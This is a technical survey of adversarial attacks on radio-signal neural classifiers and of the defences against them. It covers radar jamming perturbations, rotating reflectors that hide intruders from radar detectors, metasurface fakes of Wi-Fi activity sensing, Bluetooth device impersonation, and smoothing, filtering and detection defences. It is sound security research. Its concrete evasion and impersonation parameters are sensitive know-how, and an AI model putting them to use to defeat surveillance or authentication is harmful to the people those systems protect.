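Some military radars use a neural network to identify the type of jamming they face. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), Xing, Dai and colleagues assume the jammer adds a small perturbation to its own signal to make the network misclassify the jamming. They optimise the perturbation by expectation over transformation, with ten random draws of delay, phase and noise at each step.

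The limit allows each value to change by at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. For a signal with a constant amplitude of 1, this allows an SPR as low as 23 dB. If the jamming pulses filled only a tenth of the recording, the SPR could fall to 13 dB, because the perturbation could also fill the gaps between them.

Xing and colleagues trained nine networks to recognise ten kinds of jamming, computed perturbations on each network and tried them on the other eight. The attack succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the best rival method. An ordinary attack without modelled channel distortions succeeded 44% of the time, and applying the distortions to the whole signal raised this only to 47%. The rate reached 67% when the researchers cut the signal into three pieces at random and distorted each piece differently. A simple radio path would delay and rotate the whole signal together,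 so the cutting mainly helps the perturbation transfer between networks rather than making the channel model more realistic.

In a separate test, the attack kept a 100% success rate when the researchers shifted the signal by up to 30 samples or rotated its phase by any angle, while rival attacks fell to about 72% in some cases. This attacker has an easier task than one who adds a perturbation to someone else's signal, because the same transmitter sends both the jamming and the perturbation.

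Xing and colleagues simulated the signals, the channel and the radar's processing, and they leave tests with software-defined radios to future work. Their channel model omits reflections and Doppler spreading. Computing one perturbation took 0.8 seconds, far too long for the microsecond responses they say electronic warfare requires.

They did simulate the radar's matched filter, which compares the received signal with the transmitted pulse. In their example, the perturbation left the main peak unchanged but raised the background by 5.8 dB, almost fourfold. They argue that the radar's detector would tolerate this, but they don't report testing a detector. Many detectors raise their threshold as the background rises, which can hide weaker objects.

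### Hiding behind rotating reflectors

Akinwale and colleagues exploit this kind of detector with mmVeil, an attack that transmits nothing and costs less than $100. The detector uses a method called constant false alarm rate, or CFAR. The radar sorts reflections into cells by distance and speed, and reports an object when a cell is much stronger than its neighbours. In the common version, the threshold is

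N(P^(−1/N) − 1) × average strength of the neighbouring cells

where N is the number of neighbours and P the accepted rate of false alarms. With the researchers' settings, N is 56 and P is one in 100,000, so the threshold is 23% of the neighbours' combined strength. Five equally strong reflectors in neighbouring cells are therefore enough to hide a sixth, and they can hide an intruder too.

The reflectors have to appear at different distances and speeds, so the researchers mounted 15 of them in a circle with a radius of 0.73 m and turned the circle with a motor. They put the device on a robot that approached the radar from 15 m to 10 m in an empty car park, and adjusted the rotation every 30 cm. The radar detected no moving object in 44% of its measurements, or frames. Without the reflectors, it detected the robot in every frame.

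In a corridor, the figure was 34%. For a person carrying the reflectors, it was 15%, or 39% with absorbing foam on the chest. The robot's approach took about 670 frames at 40 frames a second, and the radar still detected something in more than half of them, so an alarm that responds to a single frame would have gone off.

The result depends heavily on the radar's settings. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack hid everything.

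| Distance resolution | Speed resolution 0.062 m/s | 0.092 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.37 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 36% | 46% | 13% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 m | 14% | 26% | 44% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.4 m | 0% | 6% | 18% | 40% | 30% |

A zero means that the researchers found no arrangement of reflectors that worked at that setting. The attack works best when both resolutions are fine or both are coarse, but the researchers couldn't derive a rule that predicts which settings are safe. Calculating the threshold from the median of the 56 neighbouring cells almost defeats the attack, because 15 reflectors affect too few of those cells to move the median much.

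Ordean and Garcia also made real objects disappear by raising the detector's threshold, but they did so with transmitted noise. Reflectors are cheaper, and they need no synchronisation because they return the radar's own chirp.

### Recreating a recorded event

A metasurface is a flat panel of small reflectors that a computer can switch. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026), Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues used one with 256 elements, measuring 36 by 25 cm. Each element reflects the wave either unchanged or inverted. The Wi-Fi receiver then measures

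H = H_static + H_event + H_meta(c)

where H_static comes from the direct path and the walls, H_event from whatever is moving, and H_meta from the panel with its switches in the pattern c.

Earlier attacks imitated only one feature of movement. RISiren switches a panel between two patterns to produce a false Doppler shift. Kortz and colleagues show that this leaves abrupt rectangular steps in the raw channel, which natural movement does not. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (2025) describes how a defender can detect these steps and suppress the attack with a second panel.

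Kortz and colleagues instead record a real event and try to recreate its channel at every moment. They measure the effect of many switch patterns and train a neural network to predict the channel each pattern produces. For each moment of the recording, they use the network's gradient to search for the pattern whose predicted channel is closest to the recorded one, then play the patterns back in order. Training the network from scratch takes about 30,000 measurements, but adapting it after a small change in the set-up takes fewer than 1,000.

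The attacker can't read the victim's measurements, so the researchers consider five ways to learn what the panel does to them.

| Setting | How the attacker learns the panel's effect | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest partner | Controls the transmitter and measures the channel in reverse | Walking, clapping and sitting down, on laboratory equipment |
| Eavesdropping on feedback | Reads the unencrypted channel reports that Wi-Fi devices send | Breathing, on ordinary Wi-Fi devices |
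| Replica | Builds a copy of the victim's set-up elsewhere | Five activities, on ordinary Wi-Fi devices |
| Eavesdropping antenna | Puts an antenna at the mirror image of the victim's position | Five activities, on ordinary Wi-Fi devices |
| Cloned object | Doesn't need to learn it; records an object's reflection on one visit and imitates it | Three objects, on laboratory equipment |

For the breathing test, the researchers recorded the channel reports while a person took 10 breaths a minute, then recreated the reports with the panel. Three published methods estimated 10.5, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute from the real recording, and 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 from the imitation. The researchers hadn't designed the attack for any of these methods. The published comparison covers only one breathing rate, so it doesn't show how well the panel can fake a dangerous change in someone's breathing.

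The activity classifier had to tell clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving apart. The table shows how often it gave the intended label.

| Input | Eavesdropping antenna | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's recording of the real activity | 90.7% | 46.7% |
| Imitation by the panel | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Imitation with its time steps shuffled | 19.3% | 20.7% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the classifier was right 92% of the time on the victim's own recordings. The shuffled imitations are a good control because they contain the same values as the attack but not its pattern of movement. They did no better than guessing, so disturbance alone can't explain the 58%.

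The attack fails for different reasons in the two settings. With the eavesdropping antenna, the classifier recognises the attacker's recording almost as well as the victim's, and most of the loss in recognition occurs when the panel recreates the recording. With the replica, the classifier already has difficulty recognising the recording before the panel recreates it. The replica result is also less certain, because its standard deviation between rounds of testing was 13 percentage points.

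The attack assumes an otherwise still room, with H_event equal to zero. A person walking past would add real movement to the imitation, and moving the furniture would make the prepared patterns outdated. An attacker who can still observe the channel can update the patterns, but one who relies on a replica can't do so directly. The experiments therefore show that a panel can fake an event in a still room, but they don't show that it can hide a real one. The attacker also has to get into the room and place the panel near the sensing devices.

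*A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes an attack on millimetre-wave sensing that falsified distance in 97% of attempts, angle in 96% and speed in 91%, across 20 environments. According to the survey, however, such attacks work best in stable scenes and can weaken when things move or the viewing angle changes.

### Near the truth, or near something else

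Kortz and colleagues contrast their attack with adversarial examples. Let M(X) be the measurement that the real situation X would produce, M(Y) the measurement of the event Y that the attacker wants to fake, and M′ what the receiver measures under attack. An adversarial example has to satisfy

‖M′ − M(X)‖ ≤ ε

and relies on the model to misjudge this small change. An imitation has to satisfy

‖M′ − M(Y)‖ ≤ δ

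where δ is the variation that the receiver's own noise would cause. If it succeeds, even a perfect classifier gives the wrong answer.

A small-perturbation budget doesn't fit the second kind of attack, because to fake a person walking through an empty room, the panel has to add everything the walker would have added to the channel. If that is 1% of the channel's energy, the SPR is 20 dB, and even a better attacker can't raise it without making the fake walker's reflections weaker. If the software first subtracts the static paths, the clean signal from the empty room is mostly noise. With that noise 20 dB below the walker's reflections, the same attack has an SPR of −20 dB. A test that allowed only perturbations with an SPR above 30 dB would exclude this attack, however easy it was to carry out.

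The error, or distance from the intended measurement, is more informative. With the eavesdropping antenna, its average energy was about 3.5% of the whole channel's (14.5 dB lower). If movement supplied 10% of the channel's energy, the error would have about a third of the movement's energy. This would fit the researchers' observation that errors look like noise in the Doppler spectrum, hide slow activities such as sitting down, and bias the classifier towards "walking".

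A more detailed measurement helps an adversarial perturbation if the attacker can adjust every value, but it makes imitation harder because the panel has to get all the values right at once with only 256 switches. When Kortz and colleagues recreated one channel value at a time in the laboratory, the error was about 37 dB below the signal, close to the 41 dB limit of their equipment. When they recreated clapping across all 16 antenna pairs and the full 160 MHz band, the error rose to about 27 dB below the signal, and the imitation failed their test of being indistinguishable from the real event. They expect that many imitations that narrowly fail this test would still fool a classifier, because two real claps also differ by more than the receiver's noise.

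## Do attacks on radio-signal classifiers survive transmission?

A receiver can also use a neural network to analyse the signal itself, either to classify its modulation or to identify the transmitter by its hardware flaws. These modulation classifiers and device identifiers often work on a short run of samples. Each sample is a complex number that gives the wave's amplitude and phase at one instant, and the network receives its real and imaginary parts as two numbers, called I and Q.

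### From power ratios to a live test

Sandler and colleagues credit Sadeghi and Larsson with the first adversarial attacks on modulation classifiers, in 2018. The target classifier used 128 samples to distinguish 11 modulations. Sadeghi and Larsson limited the perturbation's norm because it reflects transmitted power, and they introduced the perturbation-to-signal and perturbation-to-noise ratios to express the limit. For each wrong label, their method searched for the smallest step along the gradient that changed the classifier's output, and kept the smallest of these steps. In simulation, a perturbation about as strong as the noise could cause a misclassification every time.

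This attacker knew the signal in advance and aligned the perturbation with it sample by sample. To remove both assumptions, Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation, which halved the classifier's accuracy at an SPR of 10 dB and did far more damage than Gaussian noise of equal power. A version computed on a different network and shifted by a random number of samples worked almost as well. The shifts were circular, meaning that samples pushed off one end reappeared at the other. A transmitter that continuously repeats a 128-sample pattern has the same effect, because any 128 consecutive samples contain the whole pattern, circularly shifted.

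Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) wrote in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* that it was "not clear" whether adversarial perturbations would still work over the air. They also wrote that nobody had defined an imperceptible radio perturbation, although Sadeghi and Larsson, whom they cite, had proposed a definition based on noise. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller based their own definition on decoding, requiring that the receiver's filters and error correction be able to keep the bit error rate close to normal. In their experiments, one-step perturbations cut accuracy on four modulations from 99.9% to 48%, but they added these perturbations to stored signals and so did not test whether the attack survives transmission.

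In 2022, Sandler and colleagues reported the first live test. One software-defined radio transmitted already perturbed signals to another at 5 GHz. The classifier used 1,024 samples to distinguish among 24 modulations. The radios stood 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 m) apart with a clear line of sight, and the team ran one more test at 16 feet without a clear line of sight.

Accuracy was lower on signals received at 4 feet than on simulated ones, by 5.4% for clean signals and 3.7% for perturbed signals. The researchers attribute both drops to training the classifier only on simulated signals. If these figures are percentage points, transmission reduced the accuracy lost to the attack by only 1.7 points. Greater distance and added reflections changed accuracy by less than another 1%.

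Distance should matter little in this set-up because the signal and the perturbation came from the same antenna. The cable between the radios' clocks also removed frequency offsets. Phase was still unknown, and the researchers found they had to include random phase shifts when designing the perturbations.

On a second set of signals, they also transmitted two controls: Gaussian noise as strong as the perturbation, and a randomly shuffled copy of the perturbation. Neither reduced accuracy much, so the damage came from the perturbation's shape. None of the live attacks that used a separate transmitter against Wi-Fi sensing had a control this good.

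In a final test, one radio sent the perturbation while the other sent and received the legitimate signal through separate antennas. Random delays kept the two transmissions out of alignment, but the attack became only moderately weaker. This is good evidence that a universal perturbation can work from a separate device at short range, at least when the radios' clocks agree. Such a perturbation gives the attacker little choice of label, however, since in simulation the targeted versions pushed signals towards the same few labels, whichever one the researchers wanted.

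### Attacks fitted to one signal

A perturbation computed for a particular signal is more sensitive to timing. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) simulated a classifier that used 512 samples to tell Wi-Fi from the mobile standards LTE and 5G. It was about 91% accurate without an attack. The table shows its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method when the attacker knew the model.

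| SPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 24.1 dB | 62.0% |
| 18.1 dB | 44.5% |
| 14.6 dB | 28.7% |
| 12.1 dB | 12.8% |
| 10.2 dB | 11.0% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The study's SPR compares the signal at the receiver with the perturbation as the attacker generated it, so the figures leave out any weakening of the perturbation during transmission.

Shifting the perturbation by a single sample made the attack much weaker. At 20 million samples a second, one sample lasts 50 nanoseconds, the time a radio wave takes to travel 15 m. On a modulation classifier with 128-sample inputs, the weaker perturbations did no more damage than noise of equal energy once the shift exceeded ten samples. The channel-aware attacks by Kim and colleagues therefore depend heavily on the synchronisation they assumed.

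Zhang and colleagues argue that even universal perturbations are not robust to time shifts of only part of the classifier's window. The other evidence points against this. Sadeghi and Larsson tested such shifts in simulation, and Sandler and colleagues used random delays on real radios.

### Why device identification fails at such weak perturbations

Device identifiers rely on flaws that are themselves faint. A transmitter produces I and Q with separate circuits, for example, and one may amplify slightly more than the other. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, model this mismatch for Bluetooth, leaving out other flaws, as

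I = (1 − g) cos φ, Q = (1 + g) sin φ

where φ is the phase that carries the data and g the size of the mismatch. The ideal signal has an energy of 1 per sample, and the mismatch changes it by g²(cos²φ + sin²φ) = g². A mismatch of 1% is therefore 40 dB below the signal. If one device has a mismatch of 1% and another has 3%, the difference between them is 34 dB below the signal.

A perturbation at 34 dB SPR has enough energy to change the first device's mismatch into the second device's. If a classifier then identified the transmitter as the second device, its output would correctly reflect the signal.

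This fits the digital results on LoRa, a long-range, low-power protocol for small devices. In *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked a system that recognised ten devices and reduced its accuracy from 98.4% to 1.4% at 35 dB SPR. Noise made the attack easier. With the perturbation held at 40 dB, the attack misled one network on 42.2% of samples at an SNR of 50 dB and on 91.3% at 20 dB, although noise at the 20 dB level had almost no effect by itself.

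In their larger study of December 2025, Ma and colleagues tested how success depends on the SPR and on the attacker's knowledge.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Victim's network | SPR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, any wrong device | Full | Convolutional | 30 dB | 94.8% |
| Gradient, chosen device | Full | Convolutional | 30 dB | 21.3% |
| Gradient, chosen device | Full | Convolutional | 25 dB | 71.6% |
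| Gradient, chosen device | Full | Convolutional | 5 dB | 98.9% |
| Universal | Full | LSTM | 40 dB | About 80% |
| Universal | Full | Convolutional | 16 dB | 83.8% |
| Universal, late start | Different network and devices | Convolutional | 18 dB | 81.7% |

The universal attack needed about 250 times as much energy against the convolutional network as against the LSTM, so faint flaws alone don't determine how fragile an identifier is. The paper also reports 96.2% success for the untargeted gradient attack at 54 dB, higher than at 30 dB. This conflicts with its claim that success rises with the perturbation's strength, so the 54 dB figure is best treated with caution.

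Universal attacks could not cause the network to misclassify more than about 90% of packets. A strong one makes the network attribute every packet to the same device, which is the correct label for the tenth of packets that come from that device.

The last row of the table is the closest to a real attack, but Ma and colleagues simulated its timing. Their attacker uses the first two of eight repeated chirps at the start of a packet to synchronise, waits up to a millisecond, and then starts sending the perturbation. Each chirp lasts about 1 ms, so the perturbation can miss 37% of the part the network reads. Noise of equal power succeeded about 0.4% of the time.

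However, the researchers added the perturbation after the software had corrected frequency offsets and removed most of the channel's influence. A transmitted perturbation would have to pass through those steps, and the researchers ran no live test of whether it would survive them.

*Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) also used recorded signals. The transmitter perturbs its own Wi-Fi signal so that an eavesdropper can't tell whether it is one of five trusted devices. When the eavesdropper's network used 256 raw samples, its accuracy began to fall at about 33 dB SPR and eventually reached 20%. When the network used a spectrogram of the same samples, its accuracy didn't begin to fall until about 19 dB, and it eventually reached 60%. The attacker designed the perturbations on a network that used raw samples, so some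 of the spectrogram network's resistance may be because the perturbations transferred poorly to it.

### Impersonating a device over the air

In July 2026, Albousayri and Hamdaoui used a software-defined radio to mimic another transmitter's hardware flaws, which Yuan and Sahay say attackers can't do. Their attacker records Bluetooth signals from the target device and uses a neural network to estimate eight properties, including the I/Q mismatch and the error in the oscillator's frequency. The attacker's software then generates a new message with the same flaws. An optional last step adds a small gradient-based perturbation, computed on a surrogate model.

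The researchers first fed the forged signals directly into classifiers they had trained on other recordings. With 12 known devices, more than 97% of the forgeries passed as the intended device, even when the attacker had no access to the victim's receiver or classifier. With 31 devices, the rate fell to 40–50%, compared with 3% for guessing.

An additive attack that didn't copy the flaws did much worse. When the researchers allowed each I or Q value to change by up to 0.05, it did only slightly better than guessing. That limit is an SPR of 23 dB if the signal has an average power of 1 and every value changes by the full amount. A limit of 0.25, or 9 dB under the same assumptions, raised success to about 63%, but only with full access to the victim's system. At that limit, 14.6% of the message's bits were wrong.

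One likely reason is that a tiny hardware flaw can change the waveform a great deal. The classifier uses 220 samples, which last 37 microseconds. If two oscillators differ by 10 kHz, about four parts in a million, their phases drift 132° apart in that time, and a small additive change can't reproduce that drift. Ma and colleagues' system corrects frequency offsets before identification, which leaves fainter flaws for the network to use.

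Albousayri and Hamdaoui then transmitted the forgeries over four links to a receiver whose classifier they had trained on signals sent by cable.

| Link | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Cable | About 38 dB |
| 1.5 m, line of sight | About 26 dB |
| 1.5 m, blocked by a large metal reflector | 13.5–16 dB |
| 7 m, many reflections | 9–13 dB |

Success declined as the signal-to-noise ratio fell. The attacker's radio also altered the forgeries, mainly by adding a frequency error of about 870 Hz. This error rotates the phase by 11.5° over 220 samples. Even after the best constant phase correction, the remaining change is only about 25 dB below the signal, nearly as strong as the perturbation, which is 23 dB below it. Measuring the radio's errors and correcting for them in advance raised success by up to 20%, to rates close to those for direct injection.

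These live results are strong evidence that impersonation survives transmission, but weaker evidence about small perturbations. Most of the success came from copying the target's flaws, since the forgeries worked well without the gradient step. The attacker also generated the whole signal, so it had nothing to align the signal with.

### What carries over to sensing people

Sandler and colleagues' finding about a shared path applies directly to an attacker at the sensing transmitter. Their use of random phases also applies to separate transmitters, and RAFA and WiIntruder used a similar method against Wi-Fi sensing.

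The very high SPRs from device identification do not apply to activity recognition. If movement supplies 1% of the energy in a CSI recording, a perturbation at 34 dB SPR is 14 dB weaker than the movement. It has too little energy to imitate a different movement, but it might still mislead an activity classifier by exploiting a weakness in the model.

Attacks on sensing are harder because the classifier needs a longer stretch of signal. At 10 million samples a second, Sandler and colleagues' classifier uses about 0.1 milliseconds of signal. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves only 0.15 mm in that time, so the channel hardly changes. An activity classifier may need two seconds, during which the person can walk 3 m. Phase drift between unsynchronised oscillators also has about 20,000 times as long to build up.

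A repeating pattern is also less useful against sensing. A modulation classifier uses every sample, so its window always contains a full copy of a short pattern. A Wi-Fi sensing system uses only the channel estimate from each packet's pilot, which isn't affected by anything the attacker sends between pilots. To create a particular pattern over two seconds of channel estimates, the attacker has to control how the perturbation changes from one pilot to the next without knowing how the person being sensed will move.

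## What is known about deployed systems and their defences?

Companies sold proprietary Wi-Fi sensing before a standard existed. IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standard, published the sensing amendment 802.11bf on September 26, 2025. Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, in *IEEE 802.11bf*, list presence detection and environment monitoring among its intended uses. The Wireless Broadband Alliance, an industry group that has promoted Wi-Fi sensing since 2018, is now working on the transition between proprietary and standardised systems, including privacy and security.

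The amendment covers licence-exempt bands from 1 to 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz, according to ANSI's *IEEE 802.11bf-2025*. In the lower bands, it changes the rules for exchanging packets and the interface between the radio hardware and the rest of the device. It changes the physical layer only in the higher bands. Sensing in the lower bands therefore probably relies on Wi-Fi's existing pilots.

### Research systems and products

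Most of the live Wi-Fi attacks used software-defined radios and research models. Kortz and colleagues came closer to everyday conditions by using ordinary Wi-Fi devices, but they interpreted the signals with published algorithms or a research classifier. CSI-Bench, one of the data sets that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes attacked digitally, contains recordings from 16 types of device in 26 environments, including smart plugs and Apple and Google speakers. This makes the data more realistic, but the models were still the researchers' own.

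None of these studies attacked a Wi-Fi sensing product as its customers use it. The evidence is stronger for radar, because the mmSpoof attack worked on commercial car radars.

A success rate measured on a classifier with six activities doesn't predict whether an attack could trigger a false alarm in a product or hide a person from it. The product may combine several Wi-Fi links, wait for several detections before it reacts, or only report whether something is moving. Any interference that varies over time could trigger a false alarm in a simple motion detector. Hiding a person is harder, because the attacker has to suppress the changes that the person causes in the signal.

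### Would a secret pilot help?

The Wi-Fi amendment 802.11az introduced a secure ranging mode for measuring the distance between two devices. This mode replaces the fixed pilot with a pseudo-random one that both devices generate from a shared key. An outsider who can't predict the pilot will find it hard to make the distance seem shorter by faking an early arrival.

*An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) describes security and privacy as candidate features for 802.11bf, which was then still a draft. A candidate feature may become optional or be dropped before publication, and a manufacturer may leave an optional feature switched off, so a product that follows the standard doesn't necessarily protect its pilot signals.

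Suppose a sensing receiver did use secret pilots, and an attacker with a separate transmitter added a perturbation δ. The receiver would compute

Ĥ = (Hx + h_a δ)/x = H + h_a δ/x

where x is the secret pilot and h_a the attacker's channel. If every pilot value has the same strength but an unpredictable phase, the division leaves the perturbation's energy unchanged and scrambles its shape. A recording of 500 packets on 52 subcarriers would contain 26,000 unknown phases. If all these values mattered equally to the model, the typical first-order effect would be 1/√(2 × 26,000), or 0.4%, of what the attacker intended. Making up the difference would take 47 dB more power.

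The perturbation would still act as noise, so a strong transmitter could jam the sensing. Other attackers don't need to know the pilot.

| Attacker | Effect of a secret pilot |
|---|---|
| Separate transmitter with its own signal | Perturbation turns into noise |
| Relay that forwards the victim's signal | None, because the copy contains the correct pilot |
| Reflecting surface | None, for the same reason |
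| Router that scales its own pilot | None, because the router has the key |
| Malicious software in the receiver | None, because it changes the CSI afterwards |

Encrypting the channel reports that Wi-Fi devices send would remove one source of information for reflector attacks, but it wouldn't stop the reflections.

### What a defence at a fixed SPR promises

If a study reports 80% accuracy under attack at 20 dB, the worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 80%, since a better attack algorithm might do more damage. A certificate gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

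Neither result covers larger perturbations, which can include a change as modest as a router lowering its pilots by 10%.

Four studies tested defences on stored signals and transmitted none of the attacks. They also gave the attacker different amounts of knowledge.

| Study | Defence | Signals | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Adversarial training, smoothing | Wi-Fi CSI | Full knowledge of the model |
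| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | Filtering, smoothing | Modulated signals | The classifier; knowledge of the filter unclear |
| Kim and colleagues | Adversarial training, filtering | Wi-Fi CSI | No knowledge of the model or defence |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Detection | Wi-Fi CSI | From a surrogate only to the model and detector |

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the software computes perturbations against the current model and trains the model to label the perturbed inputs correctly. It computes new perturbations as the model changes, which makes training slow but adds no computation once the model is in use.

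In the revised version of their benchmark, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained with perturbations at 20 dB and tested at 10 dB, which gives the attacker ten times as much energy. The test also used a longer search, with 200 steps instead of 100 and ten random starting points instead of three.

| Task | Data | Accuracy under attack | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | NTU-Fi | 36.3% | 16.7% |
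| Activity recognition | CSI-Bench | 9.0% | 20% |
| Identification | NTU-Fi | Over 98% | 7.1% |
| Identification | CSI-Bench | Over 98% | 20% |

The activity recognisers were still easy to mislead, and on CSI-Bench they did worse than guessing. Identification looks almost secure with adversarial training, but it was already hard to attack without a defence, with targeted attacks at 10 dB succeeding only 1.4% of the time on CSI-Bench. If the defence test also used targeted attacks, adversarial training could have reduced that rate only slightly.

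The first version of the benchmark used the same budget, 20 dB, for training and testing, and the results were much better. On NTU-Fi activities, the average F1 score under attack was 76.3% for compact models and 84.2% for larger ones. The two versions used different models and measures, so the change of budget doesn't explain the whole difference. But the comparison is consistent with models performing worse when an attacker exceeds the budget they were trained for.

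Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate when it is not under attack. On UT-HAR, the compact models in the first version scored only 75.4% without an attack after adversarial training. A related method called TRADES, which trains the model to give similar outputs for clean and perturbed inputs, raised this to 85.9%. Under attack, the models scored 59.5% with adversarial training and 62.2% with TRADES.

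### How small is the certified radius?

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive the winning label, no perturbation with a norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. R is called the certified radius.

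Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report a certified radius of 0.59 but don't state its unit. Their models take standardised inputs, so a typical NTU-Fi sample, which has 85,500 values, has a norm of about 292. If the radius is in the same unit, it corresponds to an SPR of 20 log₁₀(292/0.59), or about 54 dB. For a CSI-Bench sample, which has 14,000 values, the same radius would correspond to 46 dB. The attack at 10 dB has about 25,000 times as much energy as a perturbation at 54 dB.

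Two details cast doubt on that unit. The paper's smoothing formula replaces negative values with zero, which makes sense for raw amplitudes but would erase about half of the standardised values. The researchers also trained the smoothed models for 20 dB. If the noise was 20 dB below the signal, σ would be 0.1 on standardised data, and a radius of 0.59 would be 5.9σ. Justifying that radius would require showing that noise changes the predicted label in fewer than about two in a billion samples.

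A calculation that doesn't depend on the unit suggests an even weaker guarantee. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues certify their classifier with 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, the test can only show that p is at least 0.9993, so R can't exceed 3.2σ. For an input of 85,500 numbers and noise 20 dB below the signal, this limits the guarantee to perturbations at least about 59 dB below the signal. Certifying resistance to perturbations 10 dB below the signal would take noise 29 dB above it, which would drown out the activity.

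The guarantee is so small because it must hold even for a perturbation in the worst possible direction, which has a 290-fold advantage over random noise. Smoothing may still help against attacks beyond its certified radius, but the evidence for that comes from tests, as it does for adversarial training.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation when the model is in use. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes expect sensing to run on routers and small connected devices, where classifying thousands of copies of the input for each decision may be impractical.

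### Filtering

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues combined smoothing with a low-pass filter placed in front of their modulation classifier. The filter usually removes a larger share of a perturbation than of the signal. It worked better when they also applied it to the training data, because the classifier could then adapt to what the filter removed.

Averaged over several attack strengths, the combination raised accuracy by 19.37% against the fast gradient sign method and 18.21% against projected gradient descent. Adversarial training helped against the weakest perturbations but not against stronger ones, where the filter and noise remained useful.

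The order of filtering and adding noise affects the certificate. If the software adds noise first, the filter is effectively part of the classifier, and the certified radius is R, the same as for ordinary smoothing. If it filters first, the radius becomes R/L, where L is the most that the filter can enlarge the difference between two signals. A low-pass filter that doesn't amplify has an L of about 1, because an attacker can put the whole perturbation into frequencies that the filter lets through. Filtering first therefore hardly changes the radius for a given vote.

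The certified tests used noise with a σ of 0.001. With 10,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius would be about 0.0032, which is smaller than 0.005, the smallest attack norm in the comparison of defences. The gains in accuracy are therefore shown only for the attacks tested. An attacker who included the filter in the gradient calculation might reduce them.

Filtering could be less effective for sensing people than for classifying modulation, because a malicious router can vary its pilots as slowly as people move. A better defence against such a router is to use the ratios between the CSI at different receiving antennas, which works whether or not the attacker varies the pilots quickly.

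Kim and colleagues tested adversarial training and principal component analysis as defences against GRAW, their system for routers that disrupts unwanted activity tracking. Principal component analysis keeps the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data and discards the rest. The tests used recorded CSI and a classifier with the same architecture as GRAW's surrogate.

Against an adversarially trained classifier, GRAW did better than behavioural cloning and the adapted attack by Li and colleagues. But GRAW lost more of its effect under principal component filtering, where behavioural cloning did best. A defender who tested the filter only against GRAW would therefore have overestimated it. Kim and colleagues leave adapting GRAW to such defences for future work, so these results don't show how well the filter would resist an attacker who expected it.

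A defence that protects a fall alarm from a criminal would also make it harder for residents to hide from an unwanted tracker.

### Detecting altered CSI

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to reject altered inputs. Shahriar and colleagues built one called NoiFi, which relies on the fact that a perturbation's shape matters. A neural network first reconstructs a clean version of the CSI. NoiFi subtracts this from the input to estimate the noise, then makes five copies of the noise with the values shuffled. It runs the original noise and the shuffled copies through the classifier, stopping before the final layer.

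NoiFi shuffles the noise and measures the average distance between the classifier's response to the original and its responses to the shuffled copies. It raises an alarm if that distance is large. Ordinary noise is still ordinary noise after shuffling, so the classifier's response changes little. An adversarial perturbation works because it is fitted to the model, and shuffling destroys that fit.

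The researchers tested NoiFi on UT-HAR and on recordings of a moving robot arm. They used shuffled perturbations as harmless examples. These have exactly the same energy as the attacks, so the detector couldn't succeed just by measuring strength. They set the alarm threshold so that fewer than 1% of harmless inputs would trigger it. The table shows the share of attacks that NoiFi caught on UT-HAR at this threshold.

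| Attack | Attacker knows the model | Attacker uses a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 45% | 45% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99% | 84% |
| Universal perturbation | 100% | 100% |

On the robot data, the detector caught at least 93% of the attacks of each type. Its weak result for the fast gradient sign method on UT-HAR is easy to miss because the paper's main measure, the area under the ROC curve, was still 0.94 to 0.96. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input.

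A false alarm rate of 1% may be too high for continuous use. A system that classifies two seconds of CSI at a time makes 43,200 decisions a day, so it could raise about 430 false alarms. The harmless examples also consisted of recorded CSI with added noise. Moving furniture or changing the receiver could alter the CSI in ways that were absent from the reconstruction network's training data.

The attacks may have been very strong. The perturbations on UT-HAR had norms of about 127 to 136, for samples of 45,000 numbers. The paper's description of adaptive attacks limits every input value to between 0 and 1, so the norm of the clean signal can be at most 212. If the reported norms use the same scale, the SPR was at most about 4.5 dB. A detector that works at that SPR might miss a perturbation at 20 or 30 dB, because it would have much less noise to analyse.

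Shahriar and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how NoiFi works and tries to mislead the classifier while keeping the alarm score low. The more weight this attacker gave to avoiding detection, the less often the attack succeeded, and NoiFi still detected the successful attacks almost perfectly. This is better evidence than a test with standard attacks alone. But the attacker minimised a score based on the perturbation itself, whereas NoiFi uses the reconstruction network's estimate of the perturbation. A stronger test would let the attacker target that network too, for example with a smooth perturbation that the network would keep as part of the clean signal.

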